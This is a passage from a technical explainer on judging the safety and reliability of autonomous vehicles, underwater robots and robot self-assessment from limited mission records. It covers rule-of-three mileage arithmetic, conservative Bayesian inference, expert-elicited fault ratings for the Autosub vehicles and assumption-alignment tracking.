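In the best-known use of this arithmetic, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The benchmark was the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles. For a record without failures, Kalra and Paddock solved the rule-of-three calculation for distance: *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), where *n* is the distance in miles, *C* is the confidence and *R* is the probability of driving a mile without a failure. They also asked how far cars would need to drive if some failures occurred.

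| To show with 95% confidence… | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show through test-driving alone, before release, that the cars were safe in terms of deaths or injuries.

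In the online discussion that Strigini contributed to, Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, called the figure of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles silly. Jones asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation in the first place. A company needs evidence that operating 100,000 cars is safe before it puts them on the road, so it cannot rely on those cars to gather that evidence.

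Driverless fleets have since grown large enough to test part of the calculation. The insurance paper *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) says Waymo's vehicles had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Waymo (2026) put the total at more than 220 million by the end of March, and it was 271.3 million through June. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in July.

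Waymo's total mileage does not meet the 2016 standard for deaths, which requires 275 million miles without one. Waymo's published table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether any crashes were fatal. The total is also only 3% of the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure a death rate to within 20%. For injuries and crashes, the fleet has driven farther than any distance in the 2016 table. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures also imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo uses these data to assess past performance. Before releasing a new version, it argues in a separate safety case that the version is safe enough. Kalra and Paddock were concerned with this stage before release.

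*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) roughly estimates that all autonomous vehicles had driven a combined 300 million miles by December 2025. Counting every company's cars increases the mileage, but safe miles in one company's car are only weak evidence about another company's car, which has different sensors and software.

### Using what engineers knew before testing

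Kalra and Paddock's method counts only miles. Engineers usually have other evidence before the first road test, for example from simulation or from checking a simple emergency-braking system. A Bayesian prior can include this evidence, but when nothing has failed, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that choosing a full prior distribution for convenience adds assumptions that nobody can justify and that can make the conclusion dangerously optimistic.

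Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and others have developed in several forms. The assessor has to state only a few beliefs. In the version for cars, these are the engineers' target failure rate, the probability that they reached it, and the lowest failure rate any vehicle could have, given that tyres burst and engines fail even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many belief curves fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

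Suppose the inspection drone's engineers aimed for at most one crash in 1,000 flights (a rate *ε* of 0.001) and are 90% sure that they succeeded (*θ* = 0.9). The operator wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100 (*p* = 0.01). In the least favourable case, a good drone only just meets the target, and a bad one crashes just over once in 100 flights, which makes it as hard as possible to expose by testing. After *n* flights without a crash, the confidence that the drone is good enough is at least

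*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Each flight without a crash multiplies the odds in the drone's favour by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which takes 83 flights. The rule of three would require 299.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The car then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the engineers are only 10% confident, it needs 476 million. However far the car drives, these beliefs cannot support a claim that it is more than 100 times safer. The method also becomes much stricter once people have died. In one example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion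 under a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely.

Operators may care more about completing the next batch of missions than about the failure rate. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the drone has no fault that could ever make it crash, and know nothing about how often it would crash if it has one. After 200 flights without a crash, the probability of another 200 is at least 97.4%. The worst case is a fault that causes a crash about once in 280 flights, which could plausibly cause no crash in the first 200 flights but cause one in the next 200. For the next 20 flights, the probability of no crash is at least 99.6%. Salako and Muhammad describe how Bishop and colleagues use bounds of this kind to stage a deployment. The operator starts with a small commitment and extends it as safe operation raises the bound.

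An estimate meant to be conservative can still be too optimistic. The least favourable belief curve depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing one question's curve for another causes this error. Logs that lack detail can have a similar effect. A monitor that should stop a vehicle in danger can fail by stopping it needlessly or by not stopping it, and some logs record a failure without recording which kind. Salako and Muhammad found that even an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

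### Does the prior do all the work?

One could object that the engineers' initial confidence largely determines the answer. The table applies the formula above to the same 200 crash-free flights.

| Initial confidence that the drone meets its target | Confidence after 200 flights that it crashes less than once in 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 10% | 40% |

In the car example, 69 million miles of driving raise the confidence only from 90% to 95%, and the engineers supply everything below 90%.

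Strigini accepts that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. He argues that this reflects the real situation, because nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some reason to trust it, and that an assessor should ask how much confidence the driving adds. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 1993 that the hours an airliner flew before certification added almost nothing to people's existing confidence that it would have less than one accident in a billion flying hours. Zhao and colleagues point out that methods that appear to rely only on the data also contain a prior, but it is harder to see.

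This is a good defence of the method, but it does not show where a figure like 90% should come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. Engineers may be able to answer that for a simple emergency brake with a long history. For a new learned controller, there may be no comparable systems to count. In that case, an operator should check how low the initial confidence can go before the decision changes.

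### Borrowing evidence from other flights

The drone has too few strong-wind flights for a precise estimate, but the estimate can also borrow information from its other flights. Adding all the flights together is an extreme form of borrowing. This is equivalent to starting with a belief based on 188 successes and 2 failures, then updating it with the ten strong-wind flights, which again gives the misleading 97%. Using only the strong-wind flights avoids this error but discards any useful information in the others.

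Partial pooling is a compromise. It assumes that each drone has its own success rate and that these rates vary around a fleet average. Each drone's estimate is then

(*n* × its own rate + *m* × fleet average) / (*n* + *m*),

where *n* is the number of flights by that drone and *m* is the number of flights that the fleet average is worth. If the drones perform much alike, *m* is large. If they differ widely, it is small. Actuaries use the same idea to set insurance premiums and call the weight on a customer's own record its "credibility".

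Suppose a fleet of a dozen drones averages 84% in strong wind, and the differences between them imply that *m* is 10. The first drone's 6 successes in 10 flights give it an estimate of 72%. The second drone, with 36 successes in 40, gets 89%, close to its own 90%, because it has a longer record. This method needs several drones to work well, since two would reveal little about how much drones usually differ.

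The groups must also be ones that nobody could rank in advance. It is reasonable to pool strong-wind flights across similar drones, but not to pull the strong-wind estimate towards the light-wind one. Engineers already know that strong wind is harder, so that adjustment would always make the drone look better in strong wind than it is.

The same issue arises when results differ between cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million miles of Waymo's driverless operation with human driving. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. Partial pooling would move the Austin figure only part of the way towards the other cities' figures, because the reductions of 35% in San Francisco and 76% in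 Phoenix suggest that cities do differ. Waymo's later data, covering 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. The two studies counted different kinds of crash, but the later result makes it more likely that the early Austin figure was mostly chance.

### After a software update

A software update can reduce how much past missions prove. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives new software. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no less safe, all the old miles count and the car needs no more. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million further miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million that a car with no record would need.

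The two calculations start from different beliefs, which explains the seemingly absurd last result. The calculation for the car with no record starts from 90% confidence that its engineers reached their target, while the one for the updated car starts only from the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. Engineers who have direct evidence about the new version, such as a full set of safety tests, should therefore include that evidence rather than rely only on the comparison.

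A simpler method is to discount old missions. Suppose engineers retune the inspection drone's flight controller after the ten strong-wind flights, and the new version succeeds on all of its first five. If the estimate again starts from *a* = *b* = 1, the result depends on how much weight they give the ten earlier flights.

| Treatment of the ten old flights | Estimated success in strong wind |
|---|---|
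| Count them in full | 71% |
| Count each as half a flight | 75% |
| Discard them | 86% |
| Keep the six successes and delete the four failures | 92% |

The last option is unjustified because the old successes also came from the old controller, so they deserve the same discount as the old failures. Engineers can easily drift into it when they believe they have fixed the cause of each failure. Discarding all the old records is more defensible, but the estimate of 86% then comes from only five flights, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 54%.

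How much to discount old flights depends on what changed. New flight-control software, motors or wind sensors can affect every strong-wind flight, so engineers should reset the count or discount it heavily unless tests show that the drone behaves the same way as before. If the performance standard covers only the flight, they can keep the full count after a change to the software that files photographs after landing. To account for gradual wear, the estimator can reduce the weight of every old flight by 1% each time the drone flies, so that the whole record counts for about 100 flights at most. Only about five of those would be in strong wind, so the operator may prefer to reduce the weight of strong-wind flights more slowly.

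## Judging the risk of a harsher environment from fault records

The inspection drone has flown in strong wind at least ten times, but some operators have to judge a mission in an environment their vehicle has hardly ever entered. The best-documented attempt to do this from real mission records concerns Autosub, a series of autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) that Britain's National Oceanography Centre designed and operated. Scientists wanted to send them under Antarctic ice shelves, the floating edges of the continent's ice sheet, where ships cannot follow.

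On 16 February 2005, Autosub2 disappeared under 250 metres of ice, about 15 km from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf. It was on its second mission under an ice shelf. When Griffiths and Trembanis wrote *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, they knew of only one other AUV that had attempted such a mission, and it had disappeared on its first.

In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, Brito and Griffiths cite a 2003 tally of 216 earlier Autosub2 missions, all of which the vehicle survived. By the rule of three, that puts the loss rate below 1.4% per mission, if later missions resemble the earlier ones. The same tally lists 50 faults, or about one every 42 km, which is less reassuring. At that rate, a vehicle that travels 15 km in and 15 km out has about an even chance of developing at least one fault.

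Nobody could recover Autosub2 or the log of its last mission, so the board of inquiry had to estimate how likely each cause was. According to *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006), the board thought a power failure and a command to abort the mission equally likely. It estimated a 52% chance that the fault arose during manufacture or assembly and a 25% chance that it arose during maintenance. The board accepted that the engineering was sound but called the lack of formal risk assessment a major management weakness. The centre therefore developed a formal method before it sent the next vehicle, Autosub3, under an ice shelf.

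### Why a harmless fault can be fatal

An AUV that gets into trouble in open water can usually rise to the surface and signal its position. Under an ice shelf, its ascent would be blocked by ice that is typically 180 metres thick even at the seaward edge. A remotely operated vehicle might reach it if it were within a few hundred metres of the edge. Further in, a team would have to know its exact position and drill down to it with hot water.

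Griffiths and Trembanis illustrate the difference with a fault from 1999. Seven hours into a mission in the North Sea, a software bug left Autosub1 circling at its working depth. The crew easily found the vehicle by listening for its acoustic beacon. In their worked example, the chance that this fault would cause the loss of the vehicle is 0.1% in open water, 0.3% near the coast, 10% under sea ice and 70% under an ice shelf. The last figure is below 100% only because a short mission might end before the bug appeared.

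In the centre's method, experts review each fault that occurred in open water and judge how likely it would have been to destroy the vehicle in another environment, such as under ice. This judgement replaces the fault's actual consequence. A simple count of outcomes would record the 1999 mission as a safe return, and even a long series of such returns would provide no information about the danger under ice.

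Using fault records to judge the risk of a harsher environment assumes that the vehicle would develop the same faults there, about as often. That is plausible for a leaking connector but not for faults that the environment causes. All of Autosub3's early missions took place in open water, so its fault record could not include a collision with an ice shelf.

### Asking experts about each fault

The record contained 63 faults and incidents from 28 missions, and another ten missions had no faults. The entries ranged from minor ones, such as a satellite-positioning antenna that failed at the end of a mission, to serious ones, such as a recovery line that came loose and jammed the propulsion motor. For each fault, the experts received a short description and the length of the mission, and gave a probability of loss in each of four environments. They also gave their reasons and rated their confidence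 from 1 to 5.

The published accounts differ on how many experts took part. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) mentions eight, while the technical report *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) mentions ten. Eight experts answered the direct question about the probability of loss, and three answered another version, in which they first judged whether loss or survival was more likely. One expert answered both, so there were ten in all, but the risk model uses only the eight sets of direct answers.

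Those eight experts gave 1,863 ratings out of a possible 2,016. The table shows how much the experts differed. The middle column is a simple average of the eight experts' own averages.

| Environment | Lowest expert's average | Average of all eight | Highest expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.2% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Coastal water | 0.3% | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| Sea ice | 1.7% | 11% | 28% |
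| Ice shelf | 7.1% | 26% | 39% |

On average, the experts thought a fault was about 12 times more likely to be fatal under an ice shelf than in open water. Their estimates for open water alone differed by an even larger factor, although most of them had far more experience there. Some of the disagreement arose because they imagined the same event differently. *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* (Brito and Chang, 2018) describes a fault in which the vehicle's internal network failed near a coast. Some experts imagined the vehicle drifting onto a beach, and others imagined it hitting rocks.

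To combine the ratings for one fault, the researchers used a weighted average called a linear opinion pool:

combined probability = sum of (*weight* × *rating*) / sum of *weights*.

The weights reflect each expert's confidence. If three experts rate a fault at 1%, 10% and 70%, with confidence scores of 4, 3 and 1, the combined probability is (0.04 + 0.30 + 0.70)/8, or 13%. None of the three gave that estimate, so the researchers divided the experts into optimists and pessimists and built a separate model from each group. Optimists rated most faults as very unlikely to cause a loss, though they could rate a few as almost certain to. For the ice shelf, only two of the eight experts counted as optimists. According to Brito and Chang, the optimistic model informed the decisions to send Autosub3 to Antarctica in 2009 and 2013.

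The two groups agreed about some of the worst faults. The optimists gave the jammed propulsion motor a 98% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf, and the pessimists gave it 83%. The pessimists gave their highest rating, 84%, to a network failure on the first trial mission in the record. Engineers later traced that failure to badly crimped joints in the wiring. The inquiry into Autosub2 had singled out connectors and wiring for attention.

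### From ratings to a survival curve

The ratings describe what happens after a fault. The operator also needs to know how likely the vehicle is to survive a mission of a given length, and for this the researchers adapted the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method from survival statistics. It multiplies together the chances of surviving each successive fault in the record:

*S*(*r*) = product of (1 − *P*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all faults at distances up to *r*.

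*S*(*r*) is the probability of surviving to distance *r*, *P*ᵢ is the combined rating for fault *i*, and *n*ᵢ is the number of entries in the record that reached at least that distance. In the ordinary version, *P*ᵢ is either 0 or 1. Griffiths used that version for Autosub2 in 2003, deciding alone whether each fault would have been fatal.

Suppose the inspection drone must now work over the sea, where an emergency landing would destroy it. It has made five flights over land, and experts have rated its faults for flight over water.

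| Distance | What happened over land | Chance of loss over the sea | Flights that got this far | Survival to this distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | A motor overheated and the drone landed in a field | 0.5 | 5 | 1 − 0.5/5 = 90% |
| 3 km | The flight ended without a fault | 0 | 4 | 90% |
| 5 km | The radio link failed | 0.3 | 3 | 90% × (1 − 0.3/3) = 81% |
| 8 km | The flight ended without a fault | 0 | 2 | 81% |
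| 10 km | The compass gave false headings | 0.2 | 1 | 81% × (1 − 0.2/1) = 65% |

The drone lost nothing on these five flights, yet it has an estimated 35% chance of not surviving 10 km over the sea. A flight that ends without a fault is censored, which means it doesn't lower the curve but drops out of the count of remaining flights, so each later fault lowers the curve more. The final drop from 81% to 65% depends on a single flight.

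Autosub3's optimistic curve for the ice shelf fell by about ten percentage points in the first 30 km and by only two over the next 70 km. Many serious faults had appeared early. The crew could therefore have the vehicle cover its first 30 km in open water, where they could recover it, and send it under the ice only if nothing went wrong. Its chance of surviving the next 70 km would then be about 98%.

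If the vehicle survives a monitoring distance *y* in open water, its chance of then surviving a distance *x* under ice is *S*(*x* + *y*)/*S*(*y*). This formula gives erratic answers when *S* is a step curve. If the drone flew its first kilometre over land and the next three over the sea, the formula would give 90%/90%, or certain survival, because no fault happened to occur between 1 km and 4 km. The researchers therefore fitted a smooth Weibull curve, *S*(*r*) = exp[−(*r*/*a*)^*b*]. When *b* is less than 1, the risk per kilometre falls as the mission goes on.

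Monitoring catches only the faults that appear early. The bug that sent Autosub1 in circles in 1999 took 34 km to appear, so a 30 km trial run would have missed it.

### The Pine Island Glacier campaign

In January 2009 a British and American expedition took Autosub3 to Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica to find out how warm deep water reaches the underside of the ice. Beforehand, the lead scientist had described four possible sets of missions, and the centre's director had set an acceptable probability of losing the vehicle for each. The first estimates of the risk of loss were far above those limits.

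| Planned missions | Optimists' estimate of loss | Pessimists' estimate | Director's limit | Monitoring distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 26% | 56% | 10% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, with sea ice | 40% | 81% | 17% | 33 km |
| Full set, no sea ice | 53% | 86% | 20% | 43 km |
| Full set, with sea ice | 64% | 96% | 23% | 48 km |

The team made several changes to lower the estimates. It added a monitoring distance to every mission. Engineers also redesigned an actuator that had flooded on mission 402, and the analysts removed that mission's faults from the record. The team had evidence from later trials in Norway that the repair worked. Brito and Griffiths also describe crediting the vehicle with ten fault-free 5 km missions that it had not yet made.

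The revised estimates were 10%, 17%, 20% and 23%, exactly the director's limits, because the team chose the monitoring distances to meet those limits. The estimates therefore show what precautions were needed under the model, and shouldn't be read as independent forecasts that the risk would be acceptable.

The expedition found no sea ice, which was unusual, and aimed for the full set of missions, with an accepted risk of 20%. After a test, Autosub3 made three successful trips of 30 km into the cavity under the glacier and back. On the fourth trip, mission 431, its collision avoidance failed 55 km from the edge and it struck the ice. It was damaged but returned to open water on its own.

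The crew could repair the damage, and the scientists wanted to study further a seabed ridge about 300 metres high that the vehicle had just discovered. Three of the centre's own experts, who knew the vehicle had survived the collision, gave the fault a 58% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf. With this fault in the model, the estimated risk was about 5% for each of two more missions, or 9% for both. The director approved the missions, and both succeeded. Autosub3 had covered 510 km under the ice shelf in six missions.

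The published curve, with *a* = 3,055 km and *b* = 0.5716, gives these figures only if the 48 km of monitoring count as part of the 100 km planned under the ice. If the vehicle travels 48 km in open water and then 100 km under ice, the same curve gives a risk of 8% per mission and 15% for the two missions together. That is still below the 20% accepted for the campaign, but considerably higher than the director was told.

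Autosub3's survival is only weak evidence that the method works. The vehicle had an 80% chance of returning if the true risk was 20%, but it would still have had a 50% chance if the risk was 50%. The collision, the most dangerous event of the campaign, is more informative because the open-water record could not have contained an event of that kind. The model took it into account only after it had happened.

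### Objections to the method

Critics had complained that the earlier analyses relied on one vehicle. Griffiths and Trembanis reply that a thorough study of a single vehicle's whole life is valuable in itself. This is reasonable for predicting how that vehicle will perform, but it doesn't show that the method would work for others. In *Reliability of two REMUS-100 AUVs based on fault log analysis*, Griffiths, Brito and colleagues (2009) applied the method to two small commercial vehicles operated by California Polytechnic State University. They published the faults from 186 missions between November 2003 and January 2009, and gave optimistic and pessimistic estimates of loss in the same four environments. Operators of commercial AUVs had rarely published such detailed records, so other researchers had little data to compare.

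A second objection was that Griffiths, who judged the faults in the earlier studies, was close to the Autosub team. Griffiths and Trembanis answer that the engineers ran the trials and wrote the mission reports separately from the risk assessment. Trembanis even considers this closeness a strength, because Griffiths could refine the estimates by talking to the engineers. They still accepted the need for outsiders, and none of the eight experts had worked for the centre. But the centre's own staff rated the last faults before the campaign and the collision during it, when there was no time for another long questionnaire.

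The disagreement among experts is harder to resolve. Brito and Griffiths argue that if two views are both defensible, a model should include both. This shows the disagreement that a single average would hide, but it leaves the director with estimates as far apart as 26% and 56% and no rule for choosing between them. The REMUS-100 study recommends that experts discuss the faults as a group, as the Autosub2 inquiry had done. Discussion might at least settle whether they are imagining a beach or rocks. But Griffiths and Trembanis warn that such groups can converge on an opinion for social reasons, and they cite evidence that technical expertise does not make people's probability estimates less biased.

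### Carrying the ratings into other ice

The experts rated sea ice for one case, in which ice up to 2 metres thick covered half the surface and the support ship could break through it. Asking them again for every kind of ice and every ship would take too long. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* (Brito and Griffiths, 2016) instead proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes.

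In their network, the thickness and extent of the ice affect both the vehicle and the ship that might have to rescue it. The network combines these effects with the experts' original rating for a fault to produce a revised rating, which goes into the Kaplan-Meier calculation. The ratings for open water and ice shelves are the two extremes, and the risk moves from the first toward the second as sea ice becomes thicker and more continuous.

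The network estimated a lower risk for a 2004 mission off Greenland than for the experts' reference case because there was plenty of open water, even though the ship was a weaker icebreaker. It estimated a higher risk for the Amundsen Sea, where the ice cover was complete and about 2 metres thick, so the ship would barely move. There, the 95th percentile of the distribution of ratings was between 20% and 30%, compared with 3% to 10% in the reference case.

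Brito and Griffiths checked that the network behaves sensibly, for example that the risk never falls as the ice gets thicker. They did not compare its output with actual losses, so their checks don't show whether the expert opinions that the network extends to more conditions were right.

### Testing experts against Nereid-UI

Brito and Chang attempted a test using Nereid-UI, a vehicle that can work under ice on a thin optical cable or on its own. It was new and had no fault record when five experts met in 2012, so they rated 113 possible failures from its design. The optimists' ratings implied a 55% chance of losing the vehicle on a 20-hour mission under ice, and the pessimists' implied 91%. Assuming a constant failure rate, Brito and Chang converted these figures to 18% and 45% for a five-hour mission.

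Nereid-UI then made 16 missions between 2014 and 2016. The optimists' model predicted about 13 successes and the pessimists' about nine. Brito and Chang conclude that the pessimists were more reliable and that operators should use pessimistic estimates for early missions in extreme environments.

Their own data instead fit the optimists' prediction much better. They count 15 successful missions out of 16, but their statistical test uses six, which they got by multiplying the 38% probability of exactly 15 successes by 16. The optimists' model would produce 15 or more successes about 19% of the time, and the pessimists' model only about 0.1% of the time.

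The missions were also easier than the ones the experts had in mind. Several were half-hour tests of launch and recovery, and all 16 lasted about 55 hours in total, whereas 16 five-hour missions would have lasted 80. Over 55 hours, the optimists' failure rate implies about two failures and the pessimists' between six and seven. The only failure was a mission that aborted because of a software configuration error, and it did not destroy the vehicle. An operator may still prefer a pessimistic estimate because losing a vehicle is costly, but Nereid-UI's record does not show that pessimists predict better.

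### The loss of Ran

Autosub2 had almost no experience under ice shelves when it disappeared, but Ran, a seven-metre AUV belonging to the University of Gothenburg, had a great deal. In 2019 Ran became the first vehicle to enter the cavity under Thwaites Glacier. In 2022 it travelled more than 1,000 km under the Dotson Ice Shelf in 27 days, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. The project's leader, Anna Wåhlin, told the National Oceanography Centre (2024) that more than 40 missions below ice had given the team confidence.

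In late January 2024, Ran did not appear at its meeting point after the last planned dive of an expedition. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* describes unsuccessful searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. The team had built up to the hardest dives in stages, first outside the ice and near the seabed, then close to the underside of the ice. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration reports that Ran is very likely still under Dotson, the ice shelf it had surveyed two years earlier.

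Ran's record was much more relevant than Autosub2's, but it was short. Forty dives without a loss are compatible with a risk of up to 7% per dive. At 7%, a vehicle has about an even chance of being lost within the next ten dives, so Ran's loss doesn't contradict its record. Wåhlin had not expected Ran to last indefinitely, and called such a loss "a likely end" for the vehicle.

If the estimate starts from *a* = *b* = 1, 40 safe returns and one loss give a risk of about 5% for the next dive. The university announced in *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* that it expects delivery of a new vehicle in winter 2026/27. The 5% will apply to that vehicle only to the extent that its design, crew and the ice it explores resemble Ran's.

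## Predicting the next mission from similar past ones

With assumption-alignment tracking (AAT), a robot can partly measure for itself how closely a new mission resembles old ones. During a mission, the robot repeatedly checks the assumptions built into its programs to see whether its software is working as its designers expected. It then searches its logs for moments when the same assumptions held or failed, and estimates its capability from how those missions ended. Comparing missions by their operating conditions would require engineers to know beforehand which conditions matter, and the inspection drone has only ten flights in strong wind to compare with.

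Comparing missions by the assumptions they break can help a system make predictions from few past missions. A damaged propeller and a strong wind may both make a drone drift, so a light-wind flight with a damaged propeller is some evidence about flying in strong wind. The comparison can also mislead, because two causes may break the same assumptions while one is far more dangerous.

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced AAT with a simulated robot that drives to its charger. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) generalized the method and added two tasks, one on a real robot arm.

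### Checking what the software assumes

The simulated robot has to cross a maze before a deadline, guided by an overhead camera. A mapper turns the camera image into a map, a planner finds a path through it, and a controller turns the path into wheel commands. Each program works well only if certain assumptions hold. The last column gives comparable assumptions for the inspection drone.

| Program | Some of its assumptions | Inspection drone |
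|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Images are up to date, with little noise or distortion; the robot, charger and all obstacles are visible | Satellite position is accurate to 2 m |
| Planner | Nothing moves except the robot; a path to the charger exists; all open floor is equally easy to cross | No crane has moved into the planned route |
| Controller | The wheels respond; the robot drives straight and at the expected speed | Drift stays under 1 m |

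The designers wrote 23 checks for these assumptions. One compares the latest obstacle maps with one another, because repeated changes in a map of fixed walls suggest a noisy camera. They left out a check that the camera was mounted in the right place because it was too difficult to write.

Some checks cover the programs' inputs, such as the camera image, and others cover their outputs, such as whether the robot is getting closer to its charger. The robot can run many of the input checks before it moves to produce an estimate ahead of the mission.

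Designers will miss some assumptions, so AAT adds a few progress checks. In the maze, these checks measure the robot's average speed and the share of the distance it has covered. They can show that a mission is going badly even if nobody anticipated the cause.

### From checks to a probability

A single odd reading should not change the estimate for long, so the software smooths the result of each assumption check:

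*f*(*t*) = *λ* × *f*(*t* − 1) + (1 − *λ*) × *v*(*t*).

Here *v*(*t*) is the latest result, *f*(*t*) is the smoothed value, and *λ* is 0.3. Suppose a result of 1 means that an assumption is broken. If it stays broken, the smoothed value rises from 0 to 0.70, 0.91 and 0.97 over three steps. If it breaks for only one step, the value rises to 0.70 and then drops to 0.21 and 0.06. The progress checks need no smoothing because they already summarize the mission so far.

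The smoothed values and progress checks form a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the mission at that moment. The software compares it with the vectors from past missions:

distance = sum of *D*ᵢ × |*f*ᵢ(now) − *f*ᵢ(past)|.

The weight *D*ᵢ determines how much check *i* counts. In the navigation task, it is 1 for each assumption check, 2 for average speed and 3 for distance covered. The researchers chose these values by judgement. The software then selects the *k* past moments with the smallest distances, a technique called *k*-nearest neighbours. Gautam and colleagues used *k* = 15.

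Each past moment comes with a scale factor that shows how far the rest of that mission departed from its plan:

*η* = (*T* − *t*) / *C*.

*T* is the mission's total time, *t* is the time elapsed at that moment, and *C* is the remaining time the planner expected at that moment. A factor of 1.5 means that the rest of the mission took 50% longer than planned. In the maze, the planner allows four seconds for each straight segment of the path, plus 1.2 times the path's length divided by the robot's top speed.

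The system uses each neighbour's *η* to predict the current mission's total time as *t* + *C* × *η*, where *t* and *C* are the current mission's values. Closer neighbours get more weight, and the weights add up to 1. The estimated probability of success is the total weight of the neighbours whose predicted times are within the time limit.

Suppose 60 seconds have passed, the planner's estimate of the remaining time is 100 seconds, and the limit is 220 seconds. This example uses only three neighbours to keep the arithmetic short.

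| Neighbour | Weight | Scale factor | Predicted total | Within 220 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 60 + 100 × 1.0 = 160 s | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 60 + 100 × 1.5 = 210 s | Yes |
| C | 0.2 | 3.0 | 60 + 100 × 3.0 = 360 s | No |

The chance of success is 0.5 + 0.3, or 80%. The weighted average of the three predictions is 215 seconds, which by itself doesn't show the 20% chance of missing the deadline. If the operator cuts the limit to 200 seconds, neighbour B's prediction also becomes a failure and the estimated chance of success drops to 50%.

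Unfinished missions are censored, like the drone's aborted flights, because their *T* is unknown. Suppose a simulator stops a lost robot after 400 seconds and engineers record 400 as its finishing time. If the planner estimated at 390 seconds that the robot needed another 100, that moment gets a scale factor of 10/100, or 0.1, as if the robot had finished the rest of the mission in a tenth of the planned time. Counting every neighbour from an unfinished run as a predicted failure is safer.

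The neighbours may not be independent either. The robot arm's 60 training and test runs produced nearly 14,000 recorded moments, or about 230 per run, so all 15 neighbours could come from a single run. Engineers who apply the method to the inspection drone should limit how many neighbours come from one flight.

### Three experiments

In each study, the researchers recorded one set of runs for the software to search and tested its estimates on another.

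| Study | Task | Runs to learn from | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated navigation | Reach a charger within 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze | 82, in two mazes | 82, in two other mazes |
| Markov-chain maze | Reach a goal square within limits on steps and collisions | 1,650, with at most one error in the robot's model of its world | 1,500, with two errors |
| Sawyer robot arm | Arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds | 30 | 30 |

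For the navigation study, the researchers ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes. Each run combined a change to the camera image (noise or distortion) with a change to the wheels (speed or drift to one side). Larger changes broke more assumptions and made failure more likely.

In the Markov-chain maze, a robot moves between squares but often slips in a direction it didn't choose. In one version, it moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and in each of the other three 10% of the time. The robot plans with a model of its world that may be wrong about the walls, available moves, rewards or chance of slipping. The researchers trained the software on runs with no error or one error in this model, then tested it on runs with two to see whether training on easier cases would help with harder ones.

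The Sawyer arm worked with blocks in three shapes and three colours under a ceiling camera. Its planner allowed nine seconds for each move. In 20 of the 30 training runs and 20 of the 30 test runs, the researchers changed camera settings such as brightness so that the arm overlooked blocks or mistook one for another.

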